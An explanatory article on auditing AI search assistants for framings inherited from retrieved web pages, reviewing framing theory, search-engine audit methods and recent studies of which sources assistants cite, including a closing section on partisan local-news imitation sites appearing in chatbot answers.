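# Auditing retrieval-augmented assistants for framings inherited from their sources

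## How an assistant answers from web pages, and what it means to inherit a framing

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that searches for documents, reads some of them and writes an answer from them. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, Claude with its search tool, and the AI Overviews that Google places above many of its search results. The user gets a few sentences or paragraphs with some links, whereas a search engine used to return only a list of pages by different writers.

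Those writers rarely describe an issue neutrally, even when they get every fact right. If the assistant adopts one writer's description, the user receives it in the assistant's voice, often with no sign of where it came from. A framing is inherited if it is in the answer because it was in the retrieved documents. Companies publish little about how their assistants pick and use pages, so outsiders rely on audits, in which researchers send a system planned questions and infer its behavior from the outputs. Researchers had earlier studied ordinary search engines the same way. It is fairly easy to show that an answer and a source describe an issue alike, but much harder to show that the source is the reason.

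### From question to answer

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, the model may or may not search, depending on the prompt. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes Claude as searching when a request depends on recent or changing information and answering directly when it depends on "stable knowledge". A question like "does rent control work?" could fall into either category. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 logged answers from search-enabled models and found that 15.6% involved no visit to any page. The share was 34% for Google's Gemini and 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These models date from spring 2025, and some of the logs may have been incomplete. When a model answers without documents, it cannot inherit a framing from them. The slant of its answers in that case is the model's lean.

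When the model does search, it usually rewrites the question first. In an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and may send a narrower query after the first results come back. In *AI features and your website*, Google calls its version "query fan-out", meaning several related searches for one question. The rewriting is also unstable. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of which pages these systems link to, reports new sub-queries on every answer.

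Slant can enter when the assistant turns a question into a search query, before it reads any pages. A question about a rent cap can become a search for "rent cap tenant protection" or for "rent control housing supply", and the two searches will return pages by different writers. ChatGPT may also use saved memories when it rewrites a query. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones. A saved note that the user is a landlord could presumably slant the rent-cap queries in the same way, though OpenAI gives no political example.

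The search engine then returns a ranked set of pages, the retrieved pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that ChatGPT's ranking depends on how closely a page matches the sub-queries in meaning, and that it differs from Google's and Bing's. An auditor therefore cannot run the question through Google and assume that ChatGPT had the same pages. The ranking is the second point where slant can enter. If one side of a dispute has published more, or in words closer to the queries, its pages will take most of the top places.

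Only part of this material reaches the model. Developers who use OpenAI's tool can set how much of the search results the model gets, and OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page or look for a phrase inside it. Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they enter its context, the text it works from. Search Engine Journal reported that Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, described AI Overviews as summaries built from snippets, titles and whatever further page context the system can access. A snippet is only a line or two, so if a reporter presents the other side fairly in the ninth paragraph, the model may never get that paragraph, and a balanced article can reach it as a one-sided one.

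Next the model writes the answer, and slant can enter through what it keeps, what it puts first, which words it uses and what it adds from training. The links come last, and they usually cover fewer pages than the model read. In the logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Google's system looks for more supporting pages while it is still generating the response, so some of the links under an AI Overview may have had little to do with its wording.

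How much of this process an auditor can see depends on the product and how they access it. Everyone sees the answer and, in most cases, the cited pages. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit that put 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to four generative search engines, 8.8% of the answers had no citation. Auditors can see more through the developer interfaces. OpenAI's logs usually include the search queries and, on request, all the addresses the model consulted, which often outnumber the citations. Anthropic shows the queries and the address, title and age of each result, but it encrypts the page text and gives at most 150 characters of any passage that Claude cites.

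The companies supply these logs, and an auditor has to trust that they are complete. Strauss and colleagues suspected OpenAI of trimming its logs, because the pages that GPT-4o visited and the pages it cited matched almost perfectly, yet 7% of its citations did not appear in the log. *What Drives AI Citations?*, using newer data, found that ChatGPT's own search retrieved every page it cited, which makes a trimmed log the likelier explanation for that 7%. Even with an accurate and complete list of addresses, the auditor can only download the pages again, and they may have changed. The exact text that the model received usually stays hidden, as does the process by which it wrote the answer.

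### What counts as a framing

Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) combines scattered uses of the word into one definition. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." in a text, in a way that favors a certain account of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman's example is American news during the cold war. Reporters presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side. A framing may do only some of these four things, and many sentences in a text do none of them.

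A framing depends as much on what a text omits as on what it emphasizes. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people. When the experimenters described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. Both descriptions are true, but each mentions only the survivors or only the deaths.

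Framing is easily confused with stance, slant and factual error. Stance is the side a text takes on a question, if any. Slant is the position of a text or outlet on a political scale, such as left to right. A factual error is a false statement. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example that separates framing from all three. A human editor had summarized a news story by listing the animals whose meat, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold as burgers and sausages. A language model's summary of the same story described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries can be accurate, neither takes a side on a policy question, and either would be hard to place on the left or the right. But the model's summary presents the event as a scandal.

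Both summaries would pass a fact-check, so auditors need separate methods to score framing. Entman observed that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant framing, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story doesn't challenge how the story defines the problem. An assistant that ends its answer with "critics disagree" can likewise still convey one dominant framing.

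### Two articles and three answers

Suppose a city is about to vote on a cap that would hold yearly rent increases for sitting tenants to 3%. (The city, the articles and the numbers are invented.) Two reporters cover it, and both get their facts right. The first opens with a family that moved away after a 22% increase, notes that rents have risen twice as fast as wages, and mentions near the end that builders oppose the cap. The second opens with a developer who has shelved plans for 200 apartments, notes that building permits fell by a quarter in a neighboring city after it passed a cap, and mentions near the end that tenants' groups support the measure. Neither reporter recommends a vote. In Entman's terms the articles look like this:

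| | First article | Second article |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Families are losing their homes | The city has too few homes |
| Cause | Landlords raise rents faster than wages grow | Rules make building unprofitable |
| Moral judgment | Unfair to long-time residents | Unfair to people still looking for a home |
| Remedy | Limit the increases | Build more |

A user asks an assistant what the rent cap would do. The assistant retrieves, reads and links to both articles. Here are three answers it might write.

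*"The cap would protect residents from the steep increases that are driving families out of the city. Builders oppose it."* This is an adopted framing because the assistant states it in its own voice. The problem, the cause and the remedy all match the first article, even though the links look balanced, with one article from each side, and the answer mentions the builders' opposition.

*"Tenants' groups say the cap would protect families from increases that are driving them out. Builders say it would stop new construction and make the shortage worse."* Here the assistant reports the framings, meaning it presents each one as someone's view. The user learns that the two camps disagree about what the problem is.

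*"The cap raises the question of how far a city should override private contracts. Rents have risen twice as fast as wages, but permits fell by a quarter next door after a similar measure."* All the facts in this answer come from the two articles, but the framing of the cap as a matter of government power and freedom of contract appears in neither and probably comes from the model itself.

Real answers will be harder to classify than these examples. If the second answer had given only the tenants' groups' view, it would still be reporting, but the user would see only one definition of the problem, and Entman's point about omission would apply. An auditor therefore needs to note both who voices each framing and which framings are missing. It can also be unclear where a framing came from. If the same model also describes rent caps as protection for families when search is turned off, the first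 article may not have influenced the first answer. The contracts framing in the third answer might come from another page that the model read but did not cite.

### How few readers open the sources

A user who opened both articles could see what the first answer left out, but few people open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. On visits to pages with a summary, people clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time and a link inside the summary 1% of the time. On pages without a summary, they clicked a search result 15% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary, compared with 16% of those without.

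Google shows summaries more often for long queries and for questions, so some of that gap could reflect the kind of search. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The gap remained after they controlled for the form of the query and for differences between users, but they made no causal claim.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment in which US volunteers installed a browser extension that silently removed AI Overviews for a random subset of them. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without it, so more than half of these searches led to no outside page even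 when the Overview was hidden. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the drop in clicks at 39.8%, close to their first estimate, and added that links inside the Overviews brought only about 8% of all clicks.

These figures are for Google, and users of ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently. Agarwal and Sen also sent some participants to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Clicks there were lower still, but so many people dropped out or found ways around the extension that the result is only suggestive. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they ever read AI search summaries, ranging from 72% of those under 30 to 38% of those 65 and over.

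For most of these readers, the wording of the answer is the only clue to whose framing they are getting, so it matters whether the assistant adopts a framing or reports it. Click figures show that few readers will correct for the framing by going to the source. They cannot show that it changes anyone's mind, and Entman warned that a framing in a text does not guarantee an effect on the audience.

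Researchers disagree about where the slant in these answers comes from, and changing the documents can help test the explanations. If the slant comes from the sources, replacing them with documents of the opposite slant should reverse the slant of the answer. If it comes from the model, the answer should stay close to what the same model writes with search off, whichever documents it gets. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI summaries underrepresent the negatively framed pages they cite, which suggests that summarizing itself changes the framing. In that case, the answer should differ from its documents in the same direction before and after the change.

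## What audits of search engines established

Researchers audited search engines for about a decade before assistants began to write answers from web pages, and audits of assistants still take most of their methods from that work. Search engines are easier to audit because they write almost nothing themselves and return a list of pages that anyone can open. Auditors still had to learn to tell a real difference between two sets of results from chance variation, and to separate the slant of the available pages from whatever the engine added.

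### Separating personalization from noise

In the early 2010s the writer Eli Pariser popularized the fear that search engines show people only what they already want to see. In one of his examples, during the revolution in Egypt, some users who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got travel agencies. But such differences don't prove that the engine tailored its results to each user. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) lists other reasons why the same query can return different pages. The engine keeps updating its index, its data centers hold slightly different copies, and the company runs experiments on its users. On Google, a search could also affect the results of later searches for about ten minutes. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters also returned stores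 in Hawaii.

Hannák and colleagues removed as many of these differences as they could. They sent each query from all their accounts at the same moment, from neighboring internet addresses and to the same data center, then waited 11 minutes before the next one. To measure the remaining noise, they set up two identical accounts. Any difference between those accounts' results must be noise, so only a larger difference counts as personalization. They compared lists of results with the Jaccard index, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Two lists of ten with seven pages in common score 7/13, or 0.54. Kendall's tau measures changes in order.

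The researchers then recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. Whenever a volunteer's browser sent one of the 80 test queries, two fresh accounts sent it too, and differences between those two accounts gave a measure of noise. Beyond that noise, 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results differed for the real users, with fewer differences near the top of the page. To find out why, the team built accounts that differed in a single trait, such as age, gender, browser or search history. Only location and being logged in made a measurable difference.

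Those measurements date from 2012 and 2013 and may not hold for Google today, but the design is still useful. An auditor testing whether a landlord and a tenant get different answers about a rent cap also needs a second landlord, identical to the first, as a control.

### Scoring outlets by their audience

An auditor who studies political slant also has to score the pages. Reading them all is impractical, so Robertson, Jiang and colleagues scored whole websites by their audience in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018). Using links that registered Republicans and Democrats had shared on Twitter, they compared the fraction of each group that shared each site. A site that both groups share equally is in the middle of the scale, and a site that mostly Republicans share is on the right. They left out sites with fewer than 50 shares.

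After Donald Trump's inauguration, 187 volunteers installed a browser extension that collected their Google results. Robertson and colleagues found little evidence of a filter bubble. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so giving more weight to higher-ranked results moved the average to the right. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) studied the same volunteers in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* and found that the make-up of the results also varied with the type of query and the date.

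Auditors can apply the same audience scores to the pages that an assistant cites, but these scores rate whole outlets and don't measure the framing of an individual text. The two invented rent-cap articles would get the same score if they appeared in the same newspaper. Green, McCabe and colleagues argue that people pick individual stories from many outlets, so scores for whole sites can misdescribe how partisan the content is.

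*Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar shortcut on Twitter, scoring each tweet by the inferred leaning of its author. Ten people judged the text of each of 881 tweets without seeing its author. The author's leaning matched their judgment in roughly three quarters or more of the tweets they found strongly slanted, but was almost no guide to the text of those they found neutral or weakly slanted. Framing in news articles is often mild, so an auditor who scores sources by outlet will probably miss a lot of it.

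### Splitting the slant of the pool from the slant of the ranking

A search for a candidate can return mostly left-leaning pages because the engine favors them, or because most pages about that candidate lean left. Kulshrestha and colleagues separate the two with a subtraction. They give each item a score *s* between −1 and +1. The pool is the set of all *n* items that match the query, and its slant is their plain average:

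input bias = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

For the ranked list, they first compute B(r), the average score of the top r items. The output bias is the average of these running averages, from the first rank down to the last one that the auditor looks at:

output bias = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)) / r

The top item enters every running average, so it counts most. The authors chose this weighting because users pay more attention to the top results and trust them more. What the ranking added is the difference:

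ranking bias = output bias − input bias

Suppose that a search about the rent cap matches only four pages. Two support the cap (+1), one is neutral (0) and one opposes it (−1). The input bias is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.25, a mild lean toward the cap. Now suppose the engine puts the opposing page first:

| Rank | Page | Score | Average down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opposes the cap | −1 | −1 |
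| 2 | Neutral | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Supports the cap | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | Supports the cap | +1 | 0.25 |

The output bias is (−1 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = −0.31, and the ranking bias is −0.31 − 0.25 = −0.56. The user sees results that lean against the cap, even though the pool they come from favors it. In reverse order, the same four pages have an output bias of 0.73 and a ranking bias of 0.48.

Kulshrestha and colleagues applied this to 25 Twitter searches during a week in December 2015, using the names of 17 presidential candidates and eight phrases about the primary debates. A score of +1 meant a Democratic-leaning author. Results for Bernie Sanders had an output bias of 0.71, of which 0.55 was already in the pool because most users who tweeted about Sanders leaned Democratic. For Jeb Bush, a Republican, the pool leaned slightly Democratic (0.09) but the results leaned Republican (−0.31). The phrasing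 of a search also affected the bias. The pool for "republican debate" was less Democratic than the pool for "rep debate" (0.27 against 0.40), but its results were more Democratic (0.53 against 0.31). An assistant that rewrites a question into search queries chooses the phrasing for the user.

The subtraction shows how far the results depart from the pool but not why. When the team re-sorted the tweets by number of retweets alone, they got a similar ranking bias for most queries, so popularity probably explains much of it. The scores also describe who wrote a tweet, not whether it was friendly, so much of the Democratic-leaning material in the results for Donald Trump may have been mockery.

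Twitter suited this method because researchers could collect the pool, in this case more than 8.2 million tweets. The pool was still incomplete. *Search bias quantification* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, reports that only 74.8% of the tweets in the search results were also in the pool. For Google, the researchers couldn't collect every relevant page, so they measured only the output. The results for a candidate's name leaned toward the candidate's own party, with an average of 0.63 for Democrats and −0.26 for Republicans, partly because candidates controlled almost a quarter of the sites and accounts in those results.

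When an auditor cannot access the pool, Kulshrestha and colleagues suggest comparing two engines that presumably draw on similar pages. An auditor can also use the unweighted average of a long list of results as a stand-in for the pool. Robertson and colleagues did something close to this when they compared weighted and unweighted averages on Google. But the engine has already chosen which pages appear on the list, so the auditor would attribute any slant in that choice to the pool.

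### Comparing extracts with the pages they came from

The closest precedent for an audit of inherited framing is a study of snippets, the short extracts under the links in Google's results. In *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) compared each snippet with its page to see whether the snippet was more partisan.

Hu and colleagues built a dictionary of partisan words and two-word phrases from speeches and letters by 20 Democratic and 19 Republican politicians. A term's score is (R − D) / (R + D), where R and D are its frequencies in the Republican and Democratic texts. A term three times as frequent among Republicans scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. "Death tax" scores 0.98 and "gun safety" −0.85. They kept only the most partisan 10% or 15% of terms on each side. A text's score is the average score of all such terms in it, excluding any words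 from the query.

In October 2018, researchers ran 88,745 queries, which were partisan phrases, politicians' names and Google's autocomplete suggestions for both. They collected 820,795 pairs of snippet and page. Both texts contained a partisan term in only 17% to 33% of the pairs, depending on the size of the dictionary of partisan terms. Among those pairs, 54% to 58% of snippets leaned the same way as the page but more strongly, 3% to 4% leaned the same way but less strongly, and 19% to 24% leaned the opposite way. The rest were about as partisan as the page. Left-leaning and right-leaning queries gave similar overall figures.

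Hu and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Google intended this. They found that Google takes most snippets from near the beginning of a page, where journalists tend to put the most specific language and quotes from politicians. Google also uses hidden descriptions that publishers write for search engines. When the researchers compared each snippet with only the first part of its page, fewer snippets counted as amplified.

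Much of the same pattern could arise simply because snippets contain fewer partisan terms than pages. The average snippet contained one or two and the average page 30 to 52, and an average of one or two scores is usually more extreme than an average of forty. If a page has 24 terms that score +0.9 and 16 that score −0.9, its average is 0.18. A snippet with one of these terms, picked at random, would score +0.9 and count as amplified 60% of the time, or score −0.9 and count as flipped 40% of the time. It could never match the page. The effect would also shrink under this explanation if snippets were compared with a shorter stretch of the page. Hu and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen sentences, so it is hard to know how much of the amplification comes from Google's choice of text.

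Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the snippet sees the stronger wording. A model that works from snippets, as Google's AI Overviews partly do, might also receive that wording.

The dictionary has limits that matter more for assistants than for snippets. It scores terms without regard to context, so a sentence in which a mayor rejects the phrase "death tax" scores as strongly Republican. A count of partisan terms therefore can't distinguish a framing the text adopts from one it only reports. Snippets copy text from the page, but assistants usually paraphrase, so an assistant can keep a source's framing without using any of the listed terms.

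### Whether slanted results change votes

Much of the concern about search rankings goes back to experiments by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015); Robertson later led the Google audit that used a browser extension. According to Kulshrestha and colleagues, participants searched for information about election candidates they did not know, and the experimenters shifted their voting preferences by 20% or more by controlling the slant of the results. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 20% as the maximum, citing the same research for a shift among "up to 20%" of undecided voters.

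The participants were undecided or did not know the candidates, and voters with firm opinions would presumably be harder to sway. The experimenters also set the ranking themselves, so the result shows what a slanted ranking could do, but not whether any real search engine has one. In a 2017 follow-up, which Kulshrestha and colleagues summarize, alerts about the slant of the results reduced the effect significantly. Epstein and Robertson both co-wrote the follow-up, so it isn't an independent replication.

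### Election queries in 2024

Damião and colleagues combined several of these methods and included language models. In the weeks before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they ran automated browsers that typed queries, scrolled and collected results. Proxies made the browsers appear to be in five European countries and 15 US counties. Each browser started fresh for every query so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results. The queries named no party or candidate, for example "european parliament elections" or "who should I vote for US elections 2024". The team collected 4,358 first pages from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, along with answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which number 205 by one count in the paper and 174 by another.

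The researchers counted which parties, politicians and issues the headlines, links and answers mentioned, rather than scoring outlets, and compared the shares with the previous election, the polls and news coverage. In Europe, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 32 percentage points above its 2019 election result, 30 above its polling and 17 above its share of news coverage. The other engines showed the same pattern. In the US, both parties got similar attention, but 83% of the issues mentioned on Google were ones that mattered more to Republican voters. When the economy, which ranks high for everyone, was excluded, the share fell to 62%. The other engines were more balanced.

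Damião and colleagues counted mentions but did not measure tone, so a mention in their data is not necessarily an endorsement. A left-leaning newspaper that writes constantly about the far right would count as left in an audit of outlets and as far right in a count of mentions. This may partly explain why Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2019), who scored websites in *Search Media and Elections*, found largely similar partisan trends in the results for candidates of both US parties. The findings also depend on the benchmark. News coverage already gave the radical right more space than its votes would suggest, and measuring against coverage instead of votes cuts the radical right's apparent overrepresentation on Google almost in half.

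The answers from the language models are too few to support much, but they illustrate how hard it is to trace a skew to its source. ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test, mentioned the radical right more than polls or past election results would predict, though not more than news coverage would. A skew like that of the search engines can therefore appear without retrieved documents. Copilot did have web access, and in the US the issues it raised closely resembled those on Bing, which Microsoft also owns. Copilot may have taken its issues from Bing's results, but the researchers collected only the text of its answers, so they couldn't check which pages it had retrieved.

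### What does not carry over to assistants

The formula for output bias needs a score and a rank for every item, but an assistant's answer is a single text with no ranks. An auditor can treat the retrieved pages as the pool and the answer as the output, but must then score both on the same scale. This comparison can mislead when one text is much shorter than the other, as the snippet study showed. A scale from left to right also leaves out framings that belong to neither side. Kulshrestha and colleagues propose giving each item a separate score for each perspective, but the auditor has to know the perspectives in advance. An auditor who listed perspectives from the two rent-cap articles would have no score for the answer about private contracts.

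Chance variation is also a bigger problem with assistants than with search engines. When Hannák and colleagues sent the same queries to Google from two identical browsers, the lists had almost exactly the same pages (average Jaccard index 0.998), although the order varied somewhat. With an assistant, two identical accounts can get different sub-queries, pages and sentences, so comparing against one identical account is no longer enough. The auditor needs to run each condition repeatedly, with the number of runs depending on how the questions and dates are sampled, and to use a measure that ignores harmless rewording but detects changes in framing.

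Hidden material is harder to account for. Hu and colleagues could download the page behind every snippet, but someone auditing an assistant often has only the cited pages. If the auditor subtracts the slant of those pages from the slant of the answer, the difference combines the effects of the unseen pages, the model's own lean, and summarizing.

The subtraction does leave the auditor with one useful check. The output bias of a ranking is a weighted average of the scores in the pool, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them, but an answer's bias can fall outside that range. If everything the model read mildly supports the rent cap and the answer opposes it, no weighting of the documents can explain the result, and the auditor has to look for another cause. The check works only if the auditor knows everything the model read and scores passages instead of whole pages, because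 the model may have based its answer on one very partisan sentence in a mild article.

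## The view that slant comes in with the sources

One explanation for a slanted answer is that the assistant read slanted pages. If this is right, auditors should put most of their effort into finding out which pages an assistant retrieves and cites. This explanation is strongest for recent events. A model's training ends well before an election, so it has to get the latest polls and news from the web, and it can only choose among the facts and quotes on the pages it reads. If every page about a rent cap quotes developers and none quotes a tenant, even a careful summary will mostly cover developers' concerns, such as construction.

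A single page can introduce an error into an assistant's answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), by Grossman, Liu and colleagues, describes a Google search for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" on the day of the fight, before it began. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post by a satirical sports account said that he had won. The model can't have learned the result in training, because there was no result yet. A framing could get into an answer the same way, although this example involves a false result rather than a framing.

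### What five models looked up about the same elections

If slant comes from the pages an assistant reads, assistants that read different pages should give different answers, and they certainly do read different pages. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day from October 17 to November 3, 2026. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day.

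The models differed first in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and rarely for polls, while Grok looked up candidates, issues and voting instructions alike. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site. More than half of its citations were news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. The most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

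These differences plausibly affect framing, though none of them is a slant to the left or right. An answer that relies on polls and betting odds will tend to present a race as a contest that someone is winning, while one that relies on campaign websites will tend to present it as a choice between programs, described in the candidates' own words. Two voters could get accurate answers from Claude and GPT and still come away with different ideas of what the election is about.

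The low overlap probably overstates how different the material was. If two newspapers print the same Associated Press report, they count as two sources even though the text is nearly identical. The result also leaves open who is responsible for the choice of pages. Miyazaki and Thompson, who had earlier examined AI's role in Japanese politics, call the wording of the search queries the model's first editorial decision. A model that searches for polls will find polls, so the slant of an answer might come from pages that the model partly chose.

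Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, tried to find out which step determines the sources a system cites. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 13 political parties in the United States and Japan and collected 3,861 answers. When a system cited few primary sources, its search results also tended to contain few. They conclude that the search step shapes the citations more than how the model selects from the results. User profiles with different ideologies and levels of political knowledge made little difference. This is good support for auditing retrieval, but the model could still contribute to the slant, because the search step includes the queries it writes.

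### Google's three sets of sources

Grossman and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using only Google products. In December 2025 they sent 11,500 queries to ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash with search turned on. All three returned sources for 7,439 of the queries, about nine each on average. The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure overlap between the sources, as Hannák and colleagues had done for ordinary search. They also ran a sample of 100 queries twice on each system to see how much the sources varied by chance.

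| Comparison | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Google Search, run twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, run twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, run twice | 0.46 |
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |

When two lists have nine pages each, an index of 0.18 means they share about three pages, and 0.11 means about two. Chance alone would not produce differences this large. AI Overviews and Gemini overlap least, even though Google builds its Overviews with a similar lightweight Gemini model, so similar models can evidently work from very different pages.

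An assistant's sources depend partly on which publishers let it use their pages. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, that appeared regularly in both Google Search and AI Overviews. All 21 block Google-Extended, the crawler label that lets a site keep its pages out of Gemini's training and answers. If the publishers that opt out lean differently from those that stay, the slant of Gemini's sources will shift without any change to the model.

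Grossman and colleagues also looked for a link between the sources and the wording of the answers. They made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark, and compared the answers before and after. When two answers shared more sources, they also shared more words. The correlation was 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini.

The source view predicts this result, but differences between queries could also produce it. A query with one well-known answer will tend to retrieve the same pages and produce the same wording every time, while a vague query will produce more variation in both. Source overlap and text overlap would then be correlated even if the pages had no influence on the wording. Shared words are also a poor measure of shared framing, since two texts about the rent cap can use mostly the same vocabulary but blame different people.

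The researchers' results are harder still to interpret for debate questions, such as whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming or whether to reform immigration laws. On these questions, 33.4% of the AI Overviews opened with an affirmative or negative response, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The two systems shared few sources (Jaccard index 0.10), so different pages might explain the gap. But Google may also give the two products different instructions about taking sides.

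### Election searches in Germany and Switzerland

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, audited Google's AI Overviews before the September 2026 elections in three German states: Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. According to Renascence's *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026), the audit covered 4,480 searches. Overviews appeared inconsistently, relied heavily on a narrow set of sources that included YouTube, and sometimes favored one framing over another. In *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) considers Google's lack of transparency the main finding.

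The reliance on YouTube fits Grossman and colleagues' finding that AI Overviews cited Google's own sites far more often than ordinary search did. When an Overview uses few sources, their individual slants are less likely to cancel out. If it draws on two channels instead of ten newspapers, the views of one channel's owner can strongly influence the answer.

The organization's Swiss branch, AlgorithmWatch CH, studied AI summaries before a national vote on June 14, 2026, on a proposal to keep the country's population below 10 million, mainly by restricting immigration. Voters rejected it by 55% to 45%. Supporters called it the "sustainability initiative" and opponents the "chaos initiative", so the name a voter typed already contained a framing. The team searched under both names and tracked the sources.

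This design is useful because it varies the framing of the question while keeping the proposal the same. If supporters' pages mostly use one name and opponents' pages the other, a search engine that matches words will return each side its own material. Any slant in the summary would then reach the user through the sources, but the user's wording would have selected those sources. An auditor who used only the official title would miss this effect.

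### Outlets compared with Google News

None of these comparisons scores the political slant of the sources. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, scored the slant of the sources returned by GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked each model for the ten latest online articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war and US tariffs. They ran the same topics through Google News.

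The models drew on fewer outlets than Google News, which showed an average of 19.8 per topic over the week. GPT-4o-Mini averaged 11.1, Claude 13.1 and Gemini 15.2, though Gemini's gap could be due to chance. To measure slant, the researchers used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets on a seven-step scale from extreme left to extreme right. GPT-4o-Mini and Claude returned outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini returned outlets slightly further to the left. The pattern held when the prompts described the user as rich or poor, old or young, male or female, left-wing or right-wing.

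Some of the rightward difference may arise because Google News featured the New York Times and the Guardian, which raters usually place left of center, much more than the models did. Commercial agreements might also contribute. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with a publicly documented OpenAI partnership and found that GPT-4o-Mini ranked them higher, and gave them a larger share of its results, than the other systems did. The higher ranking may result from the partnerships, but OpenAI could also have chosen partners whose articles its search already ranked highly.

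These results are relative to Google News, which has its own way of choosing outlets. A model that returns outlets to the right of Google News could still be centrist or left of center. The models are also several generations old, and Miyazaki and Thompson found different most-used outlets in late 2026. Grok's was the New York Times, which the 2025 models had underused.

### Websites that pose as local news

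The most vivid support for the source view comes from cases where people publish pages to influence chatbots. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that what AI systems absorb and repeat is a greater threat than what they create. Before the 2026 midterm elections, several organizations tested how easily partisan websites could get into chatbots' answers.

The best-known test is *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), published in Politico Magazine by analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. "Pink slime" here means partisan websites that look like independent local news. The analysts picked 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right, and wrote prompts about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. They gave the prompts to seven chatbots and got 168 answers, 48.2%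 of which included at least one of the sites as a source. In 7.7% of all answers, the text cited only these sites, although a list at the end included other sources.

ChatGPT had the highest rate, 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, 29.2%. If each chatbot got the same number of prompts, those rates are 17 and 7 answers out of 24. Claude, at 50%, was one answer below Copilot and Perplexity, so the order in the middle of the ranking means little.

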